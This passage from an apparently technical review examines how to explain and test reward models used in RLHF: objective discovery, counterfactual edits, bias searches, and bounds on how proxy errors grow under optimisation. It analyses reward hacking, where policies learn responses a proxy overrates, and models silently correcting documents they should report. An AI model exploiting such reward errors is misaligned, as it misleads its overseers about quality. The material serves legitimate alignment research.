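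| Method | Where its objectives come from | Runs with a flagged objective | p-value against Obj-Disco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | Proposals for the prompts that the summary fits worst | 58.8% | |
| Fixed-15 | 15 ready-made objectives | 44.1% | 0.33 |
| Fixed-3 | 3 ready-made objectives | 23.5% | 0.006 |
| Iter-Filter | Random choice among proposals, then the two checks | 20.6% | 0.003 |
| Limited-Zero-Shot | One request for the whole list, based on 3 prompts | 5.9% | < 0.001 |
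| Zero-Shot | One request for the whole list, based on 25 prompts | 0% | < 0.001 |

Obj-Disco clearly beats the methods that ask for a whole list at once, but its lead over Fixed-15 is only five runs out of 34, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues call the Fixed-15 list manually curated, but they report that a language model proposed its objectives from small batches of prompts and a filter removed those that failed the two checks. Fixed-15's 44.1% therefore doesn't show how well a list written by safety reviewers would do.

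In the first of the four lists shown earlier, permissiveness about illegal acts has a weight of 0.08. If the scores on that list's three objectives vary equally and independently, permissiveness accounts for 0.08² / (0.08² + 0.35² + 0.27²), or about 3%, of the variance in the summary's predictions. Anyone who dropped small terms to make the summary easier to read would drop this one first. In another run, though, an objective about describing illegal activities in more detail had the largest weight on its list, 0.52.

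The choice of prompts probably helped. Permissiveness about crime would rarely come up with ordinary questions about cooking or homework, so a search that draws 100 prompts at a time might never find it.

The judge flagged objectives based only on their wording, without seeing any responses. Its instructions were to treat ambiguous objectives as harmless, which should have lowered the rate for every method. The instructions also gave "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal acts" as an example of a harmful objective. This is almost the exact wording of the one in the printed list, so the researchers may have written the instructions after seeing some results.

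The 58.8% is not a recall rate, because nobody planted the incentive. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the harmful behaviours appeared in the trained policy's responses, but the policy could have had them before training. A method that added a harmful-sounding objective to every list would score 100% on this test. One could check whether Obj-Disco does this by running it on a reward known not to favour harm and counting the false alarms.

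A follow-up experiment comes close to this. The researchers replaced the objective with the weight of 0.52 by one that discourages harmful advice, retrained the policy, and ran Obj-Disco on it ten times. No run produced a harmful objective. If each run had still had a 58.8% chance of finding one, the probability of ten misses would have been about 0.01%, so Obj-Disco evidently doesn't find harmful objectives in every policy. But ten runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the result is compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

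## Editing responses to see whether the reward moves

Researchers can also test each objective in a summary separately by changing one behaviour in a response, trying to leave everything else alone, and checking whether the reward changes. An objective can predict the reward well and still fail this test, as length would in the earlier example where the reward depended only on detail.

When the explanation is a weighted sum, the test can check the exact size of the change in reward. The summary for the wine-stain question gave "gives concrete steps" a weight of 0.4. If an edit raises the judge's score on that objective from 3 to 9 and changes no other score, the reward should rise by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. Published tests are less strict. Some measure the average effect of a behaviour that a response either has or lacks, and others check only whether the reward moves in the right direction.

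### The average treatment effect

Medical researchers use the term "average treatment effect" (ATE) for the difference a treatment makes to patients on average. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, apply the idea to reward models:

ATE = E[ r(x, Y(1)) − r(x, Y(0)) ].

Y(1) is a response with the behaviour, Y(0) is the same response without it, and E averages over prompts and responses.

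The effect of an edit on reward may depend on which responses are edited. Suppose a reward model rewards safety warnings, but only on dangerous topics. Responses that already contain a warning are mostly about dangerous topics, so removing the warnings would lower the reward a lot. Responses without a warning are mostly about harmless topics, so adding one would barely raise the reward. To predict what training will add to a policy's responses, one needs to measure the effect of adding the behaviour to responses that lack it.

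A dataset contains only one version of each response, so the average treatment effect (ATE) of a behaviour on reward can't be calculated directly. The naive estimate is the average reward of responses with the behaviour minus the average reward of those without it. This estimate also includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups, such as length.

### Why RATE rewrites each response twice

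A language model can write the missing version, but it usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when instructed to change only the tone. RATE deals with this in four steps.

1. A language model rewrites the response to add the behaviour, or to remove it if it is already there.
2. The model rewrites its own rewrite to reverse that change.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the program subtracts the score of the version without the behaviour from the score of the version with it.
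4. The program averages these differences over all the responses.

The calculation doesn't use the original response's reward. In a hypothetical example, a friendly tone adds 0.5 to the reward, typos subtract 2, and the rewriter always corrects typos.

| Original response | Original reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect using one rewrite | Effect using two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with typos | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
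| Friendly, no typos | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfriendly, no typos | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfriendly, no typos | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | 0 | 0.5 |

The friendly originals average 2.0 and the unfriendly ones 2.5, so the naive estimate is −0.5 and friendliness seems to lower the reward. Comparing each original with one rewrite gives 0, because correcting the typos in the first row cancels the benefit of friendliness in the other rows. Only comparing two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives the right answer.

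Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the behaviour. The first condition is plausible for typos but doubtful for many objectives in a summary. A rewriter will probably lengthen an answer when making it more helpful and shorten it when making it less helpful, so those changes don't cancel.

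One of the printed rewrites was meant to change only the sentiment of a response about what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to", and the reward from ArmoRM fell from 0.107 to 0.039. A second rewrite restored the meaning, and the reward rose to 0.109. RATE would attribute the whole difference of 0.07 to sentiment, although the negative version also made a different claim about the degree.

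### What the double rewrite changes

Reber and colleagues tested the method by measuring how starting with a vowel affects a film review's reward, because they knew it should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and its first and second rewrites both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, which gives the vowel an effect of −2 points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, which gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

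The single rewrite did better in a second test, which measured the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The researchers selected the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate rose as this correlation strengthened. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

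On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Single and double rewrites also gave clearly different estimates. For eight printed examples, all answers to questions on Reddit, ArmoRM's scores give an average length effect of 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. These are far too few examples for a reliable estimate, but they suggest why the methods differ. When GPT-4o lengthened a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it also tidied the formatting, and most of the reward remained when it shortened the list again.

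Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. That fits the audit mentioned earlier, which found almost no bias towards long answers in judges. But asking a rewriter to make a response "longer" is vague, and the size of the effect depends on how much text the rewriter adds. Comparing the effect with the weight on length in a summary would require a fixed unit, such as the effect per hundred words.

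### Edits that reverse a preference

RATE averages over many responses, whereas *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single comparison and looks for edits that would reverse it. For each of 15 preset attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and then rewrites the text around them. It makes the winning response worse on that attribute, or the losing response better. The edit has flipped the preference if the rewritten winner scores below the original loser, or the rewritten loser scores above the original winner.

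The share of comparisons that flip measures how sensitive the reward model is to the attribute. The researchers calculated it for three small open reward models. On prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the only model trained on that data was unusually sensitive to harmlessness, to avoiding an answer and to sensitive information. When the researchers edited the winning responses, its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. The edits therefore revealed a difference that one would expect from the training data.

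Editing responses can also reveal differences between models that a summary of their preferences would miss. Two of the models preferred a response that declined to identify the owner of a phone number. For one of them, making the response ruder or less assertive was enough to reverse the preference. For the other, among the five edits that lowered its reward most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first model doesn't recognise the privacy problem. That goes too far, because the sensitivity edit reversed the first model's preference as well.

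Flip rates are an imperfect measure of an objective's effect because they depend partly on how close the original responses' rewards were. An edit that lowers the reward by 3 points flips a comparison with a gap of 2 but not one with a gap of 4. The prompt also tells GPT-4o to make the response better or worse overall, not just on the chosen attribute, so a flip may reflect a general change in quality.

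The direction of the edit also matters. The attributes that mattered most when GPT-4o worsened the winning response often differed from those that mattered most when it improved the losing one. Correlations between the two attribute rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, so a single weight per objective can't describe both rankings.

Some edits revealed behaviour that would have been hard to anticipate. GPT-4o often made replies such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". In 110 such cases, one small reward model scored the rude version higher 75% of the time. Two larger 8-billion-parameter models did so 30% and 15% of the time.

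### Training an explainer on successful edits

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and describe what made one score higher, using its own words instead of preset attributes. Training has three stages.

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several behaviours for each of 4,000 new pairs. An editing model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
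3. Behaviours that raise the reward when added and lower it when removed become good examples. An equal number of other proposals become bad ones. Further training makes the explainer more likely to produce the good ones.

The researchers then tested three behaviours for each of 300 new pairs. They also asked a judge which response showed each behaviour more strongly, and counted how often the judge chose the response with the higher reward. The table gives the results for FsfairX, an open reward model, with the explainer that scored best on both measures.

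| Source of the explanation | Judge picks the winner | Adding it raises the reward | Removing it lowers the reward | Both edits work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes, chosen by GPT-4o | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, in its own words | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after full training | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

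The fully trained explainer's descriptions point to the winner 91.6% of the time, but fewer than half of the behaviours it names move the reward as expected in both directions. The gap is similar for two other reward models. Both edits worked for at most 41.4% and 45.3% of the named behaviours, and the explainers that reached those rates had descriptions that pointed to the winner 86.2% and 87.5% of the time.

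### Why the prediction figure is so much higher

The 91.6% doesn't measure prediction in the sense of the pairwise agreement tests, because the explainer is shown which response scored higher and then describes that same pair. The judge isn't shown this and sees the two responses in random order, but it only has to find the one that fits the description. Any statement that is true of the higher-scoring response and false of the other is enough. If only the higher-scoring response mentioned Belgium, "mentions Belgium" would lead the judge to the right answer even if the mention had no effect on the reward.

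A stricter test would take behaviours from one set of pairs and apply them to pairs the explainer hasn't seen. Another useful control would be to tell the explainer that the loser had won. If the judge then picked the loser about 90% of the time, the original figure would not be evidence about the reward model.

The 48.4% is also hard to interpret on its own. If every edit moved the reward up or down at random, both edits would work for 25% of behaviours, and neither would work for another 25%. In the table, neither edit worked for 25% of the trained explainer's behaviours and 46% of GPT-4o's. A likely reason for GPT-4o's higher figure is that some of its behaviours could not be tested. The editing procedure discards a behaviour unless it is clearly present in the winner and weaker or absent in the loser. Discarded behaviours probably count as failures, because the trained explainer's 48.44%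 is 436 out of 900, and 900 is the total number of behaviours it proposed.

If so, part of the explainer's improvement comes from describing the two responses more accurately, which would help in both tests. If every behaviour for which both edits worked also pointed the judge to the winner, then both edits worked for 53% of the trained explainer's behaviours that pointed to the winner, compared with 48% of GPT-4o's. This would shrink the trained explainer's lead from 13 points to 5.

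### What can go wrong with an edit

If an edit doesn't change the reward, that doesn't prove the behaviour has no effect on it, since the editor may have changed too little. He et al. reduce this risk by having a model first find the phrases that show the behaviour. On 50 pairs, two judges gave the resulting edits average scores above 9 out of 10. Without this step, the scores for removing a behaviour were 8.0 and 8.4. One of the judges was the model that wrote the edits, so its scores are weaker evidence.

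An edit that looks small can also change too much. In one printed example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the behaviour is answering directly before giving context. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled response, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new sentence is direct, but it also supplies a clear and correct answer that the response lacked. For a summary with several objectives, the judge could score the edited response on all of them. That would show whether only the intended score had changed, but it wouldn't detect changes in anything the summary leaves out.

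Some attributes don't make sense for some responses. When Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". A reward model might give this a low score because it is odd, whatever its sentiment. They therefore use only datasets where the attribute makes sense throughout. This makes the estimates more trustworthy but leaves the reward model untested on other prompts.

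Behaviours also interact. In one example, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the losing response says four. The explainer named three behaviours of the winning response, including describing the object's physical structure. Added separately to the losing response, they raised its reward by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points, a total of 12.8, but the gap between the two responses was only 6.7. Removing them separately from the winning response lowered its reward by a total of 3.3 points. Perhaps several of the additions corrected the same mistake, which needs correcting only once. Whatever the reason, no fixed set of weights for the behaviours could reproduce these numbers. Adding and removing behaviours in combination would show how much they overlap, but would require many more edits.

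He and colleagues count any change in the right direction as a success, however small. In the MacBook example, adding one behaviour raised the reward by 5.6 points and removing it lowered the reward by only 0.3, but the removal still counted. Even a meaningless rewording will usually change a score slightly. Rewriting responses without changing the behaviour would show how large these changes are, and only effects clearly above that level should count. Reber and colleagues report effects in standard deviations with confidence intervals, which makes it easier to judge whether the effects matter.

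### When artificial and natural pairs disagree

Even a well-controlled comparison may not show which responses win in practice. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) study language models that silently correct a document when they are supposed to report what it says. The researchers wanted to know whether the open reward model for Tulu 3, a family of language models, encourages this.

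The first pairs of responses were built from fixed templates. In each pair, one response reported the document's claim accurately and the other didn't, but both had the same length, tone and fluency. On safety-related documents, the reward model scored the accurate report higher in 78.6% of 772 pairs. The rate ranged from 50.0% for health misinformation to 93.9% for one kind of social bias.

Zahraei and colleagues then replaced the templates with reports that language models had written. The inaccurate reports now scored slightly higher on average, by 0.07 points, or 0.14 in a second version of the analysis, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers explain that real inaccurate reports tend to be fluent, well-organised corrections, which score well for their quality, whereas the inaccurate templates were cruder.

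Both results can be right. The templates suggest that accuracy raises the reward when everything else is equal, but in real responses other things vary too, and better writing seems to make up for the inaccuracy. A summary that gives accurate reporting a positive weight could therefore pass an editing test, but that wouldn't show that training will make a policy report documents accurately. If the inaccurate templates were also cruder than the accurate ones they were compared with, some of the 78.6% reflects quality rather than accuracy.

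### Using edits to find biases

Edits can also help find objectives that nobody has suspected. In the search that found the bias towards triple spaces, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy have language models propose possible biases, test them, and then propose more. He et al. instead use their trained explainer. They take 50 pairs and keep a behaviour only if the reward model disagreed with people about the pair and both edits worked. GPT-5.5 then groups and filters the remaining behaviours.

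For RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model, this produced six candidate biases:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- using polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own context back to them
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- using more decisive wording
- adding precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

Keeping only the pairs where the reward model disagrees with people is useful because it excludes behaviours that people also want, but it leaves few pairs. If the model disagreed with people on a quarter of the 50 pairs, only 12 or 13 would remain, and a rare bias like the one towards triple spaces would almost certainly not appear in them.

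He and colleagues also compiled a broader list of 15 preferences for the same reward model, based on 100 pairs. The list includes both answering plainly with little digression and expanding beyond the question with background and wider implications. Each could be right for different prompts, but the list has no weights to show which matters more or when. They don't describe using edits to filter this list, so it may include behaviours that distinguish the winning responses without affecting the reward.

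The researchers also tested the six biases in a more practical way. They inserted them into responses that people had rejected, then fine-tuned the reward model to keep scoring those responses below the preferred ones. They did the same for two other reward models, using biases found in each. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead reward models.

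| Reward model | Before | After training on ordinary pairs | After training that included edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Most of the improvement for RM-Mistral-7B and Skywork, and more than half for FsfairX, came from extra training of any kind. The edited pairs added 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points respectively. The first two gains suggest that the explainer found real weaknesses, but training on any superficial edits might have helped. Training on pairs edited to insert behaviours that had failed the editing test would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right behaviours.

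## What a good fit guarantees once a policy is optimised

The tests so far evaluate a summary on existing responses. Training a policy on the summary shifts the policy's responses towards whatever the summary scores highly, including responses that score highly only because the summary is wrong about them.

A summary can have a high R² and still be very wrong about responses that the original policy rarely gives. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a summary has an R² of 0.9 on the original policy's responses, which leaves an average squared error of 0.1. If all of that error falls on responses with a total probability of p, the root-mean-square error on them is √(0.1 / p). For responses that the original policy gives once in a billion times, that is 10,000 standard deviations. R² doesn't rule out an error that large, though a real summary is unlikely to be that wrong.

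R² also counts overrating and underrating equally, although they have different consequences. The policy misses good responses that the summary underrates and learns to give bad ones that it overrates.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse the problem in a simplified mathematical model. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward, so a mild error among high-reward responses can have a large effect. They therefore give those responses extra weight when fitting the reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model during policy training with weights that correct for the policy's drift, which improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

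Most of this theory compares a reward model with what people really want. The same mathematics applies if the summary replaces the reward model and the reward model replaces what people really want. This second comparison is much easier to check, because developers can have the reward model score any response they choose.

### The worst case

Take one prompt, and write π₀ for the original policy and π for the optimised one. Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the amount by which the summary overrates response y. We can shift the summary's scores so that e averages zero under π₀, since neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning depends on a per-prompt constant. Let w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y), which is how many times as likely the response has become. Then

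E_π[e] = E_π₀[w·e] = E_π₀[(w − 1)·e].

The last step works because e averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

E_π[e] ≤ √E_π₀[e²] × √E_π₀[(w − 1)²].

The first factor is the summary's RMSE on ordinary responses, and it is the only one that a better fit reduces. The second is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two policies are.

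For best-of-n, the second factor has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. Any of the n draws can be the winner, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so w = n·u^(n−1). The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), which gives

chi-squared divergence = n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the same quantity in the form (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), as an upper bound that also holds when scores are tied.

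With a within-prompt R² of 0.9, the RMSE is 0.316. The average overrating of the selected response is at most 0.316 × 2.69 ≈ 0.85 for n = 16, and 0.316 × 7.02 ≈ 2.2 for n = 100. If rewards are normally distributed, selecting by the reward itself gains 1.77 on average for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. So the errors could cancel about half of the gain in the first case and most of it in the second. The bound grows roughly with √n and the gain only with √(log n), so when n is large enough, the fit no longer guarantees any gain.

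### The benign case

If the summary's predictions and the rewards are jointly normal, and a regression has set the summary's scale, the errors are independent of the predictions. Choosing a response with a high prediction therefore doesn't favour a large error. The predictions have a variance of 0.9, and selecting by them keeps √0.9, or about 95%, of the gain for any n.

A different summary with the same R² could do far worse. Suppose it is exactly right about 99% of responses and overrates the other 1% by 3.2 standard deviations, which puts them above all the others. "Cites sources" might behave like this if the judge gave full marks for invented references. The variance of the error is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3.2² ≈ 0.1, so R² is still 0.9. But best-of-16 returns one of the overrated responses 15% of the time, and best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time.

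| | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selecting by the reward itself | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| Gain from selecting by the summary, jointly normal case | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Average overrating in the 1% example | 0.44 | 1.98 |
| Largest average overrating the bound allows | 0.85 | 2.22 |

These cases differ in the tail of the error distribution, which R² doesn't measure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the tail can determine whether training with a KL penalty improves the true reward. If the errors are independent of the true reward and large ones are rare enough ("light-tailed"), optimisation can raise the true reward arbitrarily high. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no improvement in the true reward.

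A weighted sum of a judge's scores from 1 to 10 has a maximum, which probably makes the most extreme errors less likely. Large errors remain possible, because a response could score 10 on every objective and still contain something that the reward model scores very low.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the √n growth in the inequality can actually occur, by constructing cases where the loss from best-of-n grows at about that rate. Their upper bound on this loss has one term that shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and another that grows as √(n × squared error). In an experiment on school maths problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased.

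A developer evaluating a summary doesn't need to rely on the bound. They can draw 100 responses per prompt, pick the one the summary scores highest and the one the reward model scores highest, and compare their rewards. This takes no training and measures the retained gain directly. I would trust this measurement more than any R², but it covers only policies that stay about as close to the original policy as best-of-100 sampling does.

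Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. If the summary's scores are normally distributed, the best policy at a KL divergence of k gains √(2k) standard deviations, but its chi-squared divergence is e^(2k) − 1. At k = 5, the gain is 3.2 and the bound on the average overrating is 47, which is too loose to be useful.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same inequality to define and prevent reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. With both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

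true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared divergence)).

With ρ² = 0.9 and normal scores, this guarantees a gain of at least 0.96 for best-of-16 and 0.30 for best-of-100.

The formula also shows how to use R² to set a penalty during optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty is the square root of the chi-squared divergence times σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A better fit therefore permits a weaker penalty, and raising ρ² from 0.9 to 0.975 halves it.

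Their language model experiment resembles a test of a summary, because it uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The original policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, even though the two rewards were correlated at the start. Training with the usual KL penalty gave 16.81, and with the chi-squared penalty 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the theory supports switching to the chi-squared penalty more strongly than this result does.

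Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the same mismatch in terms of regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible one. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions where a reward function with that error still leads to a policy with high regret. Penalties for moving away from the original policy don't remove the problem in general. So no value of R² is safe for every task, and the safe value for a given task depends on how well the test responses cover what the policy might do.

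### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also looked for a distance between two reward functions that limits regret and requires no training. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because it depends on the reward's scale. For example, a tiny reward and its negative are close together by this measure but rank policies in opposite orders (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*).

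Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward for each move. The best policy stays the same if one multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. EPIC cancels such additions by combining each reward with averages over randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards on a chosen sample of moves, and the distance is

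D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The regret from using the other reward's best policy is at most 16·K·‖r‖·D / (1 − γ). Here ‖r‖ is the size of the reward, and K is large enough that no move is more than K times as common under either best policy as in the sample.

For a chatbot that answers once, the prompt is the state, the response is the action and γ can be 0. The only permitted additions are then per-prompt offsets c(x), so EPIC is close to a within-prompt correlation. A correlation of √0.9 gives an EPIC distance of 0.16. If ‖r‖ is 1, the regret bound at that distance is about 2.6K, which is more than the whole gain from best-of-100 even when K is 1.

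In practice K would be enormous. The best policy for a reward always gives the highest-scoring response, and if that response has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sampled, K is at least a trillion. Sampling all possible responses evenly is no better, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 responses of 200 tokens.

Another difficulty is that EPIC averages over actions drawn without regard to the state. For a chatbot, that means scoring a recipe as the answer to a maths question. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. A summary might agree with a reward model about all the relevant answers but disagree wildly about irrelevant ones.

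STARC is a family of distances that use information about the environment. Computing one takes three steps.

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only in ways that never affect the ranking of policies. One method subtracts the value that a reference policy expects from the current state and adds the discounted value of the next.
2. Divide each standard version by its size, which removes differences of scale.
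3. Measure the distance between the results.

For a single answer, the first step subtracts the average reward of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need irrelevant answers.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. If the distance between two rewards is small, switching to a policy that scores higher on one can't greatly lower the score on the other. If the distance is large, some such switch does. EPIC gives no lower bound, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores the environment and so can be large even when the agent's actions make no difference. Skalse and colleagues also show that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret as they define it.

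These guarantees assume a finite number of states and actions, and they cover every possible policy. With 10^1000 possible responses, a sample of a few thousand covers almost none of them, and the constants in the bounds may be too large to be useful. For an agent that browses the web or talks to users over many turns, STARC also requires a model of how websites and users respond. The subtraction and rescaling are still worth using on a sample, but they give a descriptive statistic, not a guarantee. The guarantees are also stronger than most developers need, since training with a KL penalty won't reach most of the policies that the worst case includes.

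### Which properties predict the outcome of training

More recently, researchers have studied which measurable properties of a reward model predict how well a policy trained on it will do. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which compares reward models of different sizes, reports that higher accuracy on RewardBench didn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more.

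Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. To test this, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and made a copy that kept its rankings but shrank the differences between scores. The copy had perfect accuracy, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models.

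Across the reward models, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of models, and including the artificial copy makes accuracy look worse than it usually would.

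A summary with 100% pairwise agreement could therefore be ideal for best-of-n, which depends only on rankings, but poor for reinforcement learning. In the first few passes, training on some of the less accurate reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. A policy trained on a summary could therefore do better for a while than one trained on the target, even if the summary is not especially faithful. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, so a result for one policy may not hold for another.

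Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict specific changes in behaviour. Their formula is

change in a feature ≈ κ × average within-prompt covariance of the feature with the change in reward,

where κ depends on the amount of training. The feature could be length or the number of headings. Computing the covariance takes only samples from the current policy and scores from the old and new reward models.

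Replacing the target with a summary changes the reward by r̂ − r, the summary's error. If this error tends to be higher for longer responses to the same prompt, the formula predicts that a policy trained on the summary will write longer responses than one trained on the target. The covariance shows which behaviours the errors encourage, which R² can't show because it measures only the size of the errors.

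The researchers made eight altered reward models that rewarded headings, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did. They fixed their forecasts before doing 54 training runs from six starting policies. As their plan required, they excluded two of the altered models because response length ran out of control. For the other six, the formula correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which its forecasts agreed across the starting policies, and it explained 82% of the measured change after 200 steps.

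They also tried a forecast based on a list of features, each weighted by how much the reward changed when they deleted that feature from responses. This is much like using a summary whose weights come from editing tests, and it explained only 50%. Most of the shortfall was in length, which had no weight on the list. The separate effects also didn't sum to the combined effect. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the original reward by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49.

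Quality was harder to forecast. The researchers used the original reward model, which none of the runs trained on, to score the responses from every run, and measured the gap between these scores and those of two stronger reward models. They used the same covariance to predict which alterations would widen this gap most. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the altered models had reversed, although the ranking of some genuine reward model upgrades held. Recomputing the covariance at a later checkpoint showed that some incentives had grown or changed sign, so a developer relying on these forecasts would need to repeat them as the policy changes.

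## Training a model on the summary

Training a policy on the summary is the most direct way to find out how the summary's errors affect a policy. Researchers train one policy on the target reward and another, from the same starting model, on the summary. They then score both policies' responses with the target reward. Unlike the regret bounds above, this test needs no assumptions about where the errors lie. It also uses the responses that the summary encourages, so if the policy learns to write answers that the summary overrates, its target reward will be lower.

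### Model-Fit and the Obj-Disco experiments

Chen and colleagues call their version of the test Model-Fit:

Model-Fit(t) = (mean target reward of the summary-trained policy at checkpoint t) / (mean target reward of the target-trained policy at its last checkpoint).

A value of 1 means that the two policies earn the same target reward on average.

They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to each prompt, eight in these experiments, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The published results cover 16 settings, eight for each model.

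| Target reward | Task | Algorithm | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three planted objectives with equal weights | Summaries of Reddit posts; dialogue | PPO and GRPO | 8 |
| DeBERTa, an open reward model | Summaries of Reddit posts; dialogue | GRPO | 4 |
| Skywork-V2, an open reward model with 3 billion parameters | Mixed prompts, including maths, coding and safety | GRPO | 2 |
| The researchers' own reward model for humour | General instructions | GRPO | 2 |

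They scored every checkpoint on two random sets of 100 test prompts. They ran each experiment three times but describe their curves as averages over six trials, probably because they counted each set of prompts separately. If so, they treated two measurements of one trained policy as two training runs, and the error bars understate how much the result varies from run to run.

Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco was the only method to consistently exceed 0.90 in all settings. They plot the scores of the two simpler methods, Zero-Shot and Iter-Filter, but don't give the numbers. Zero-Shot, which asks for the whole list of objectives at once, sometimes came close to Obj-Disco but varied more. They claim that Obj-Disco scored higher than the simpler methods in most but not all of the additional settings.

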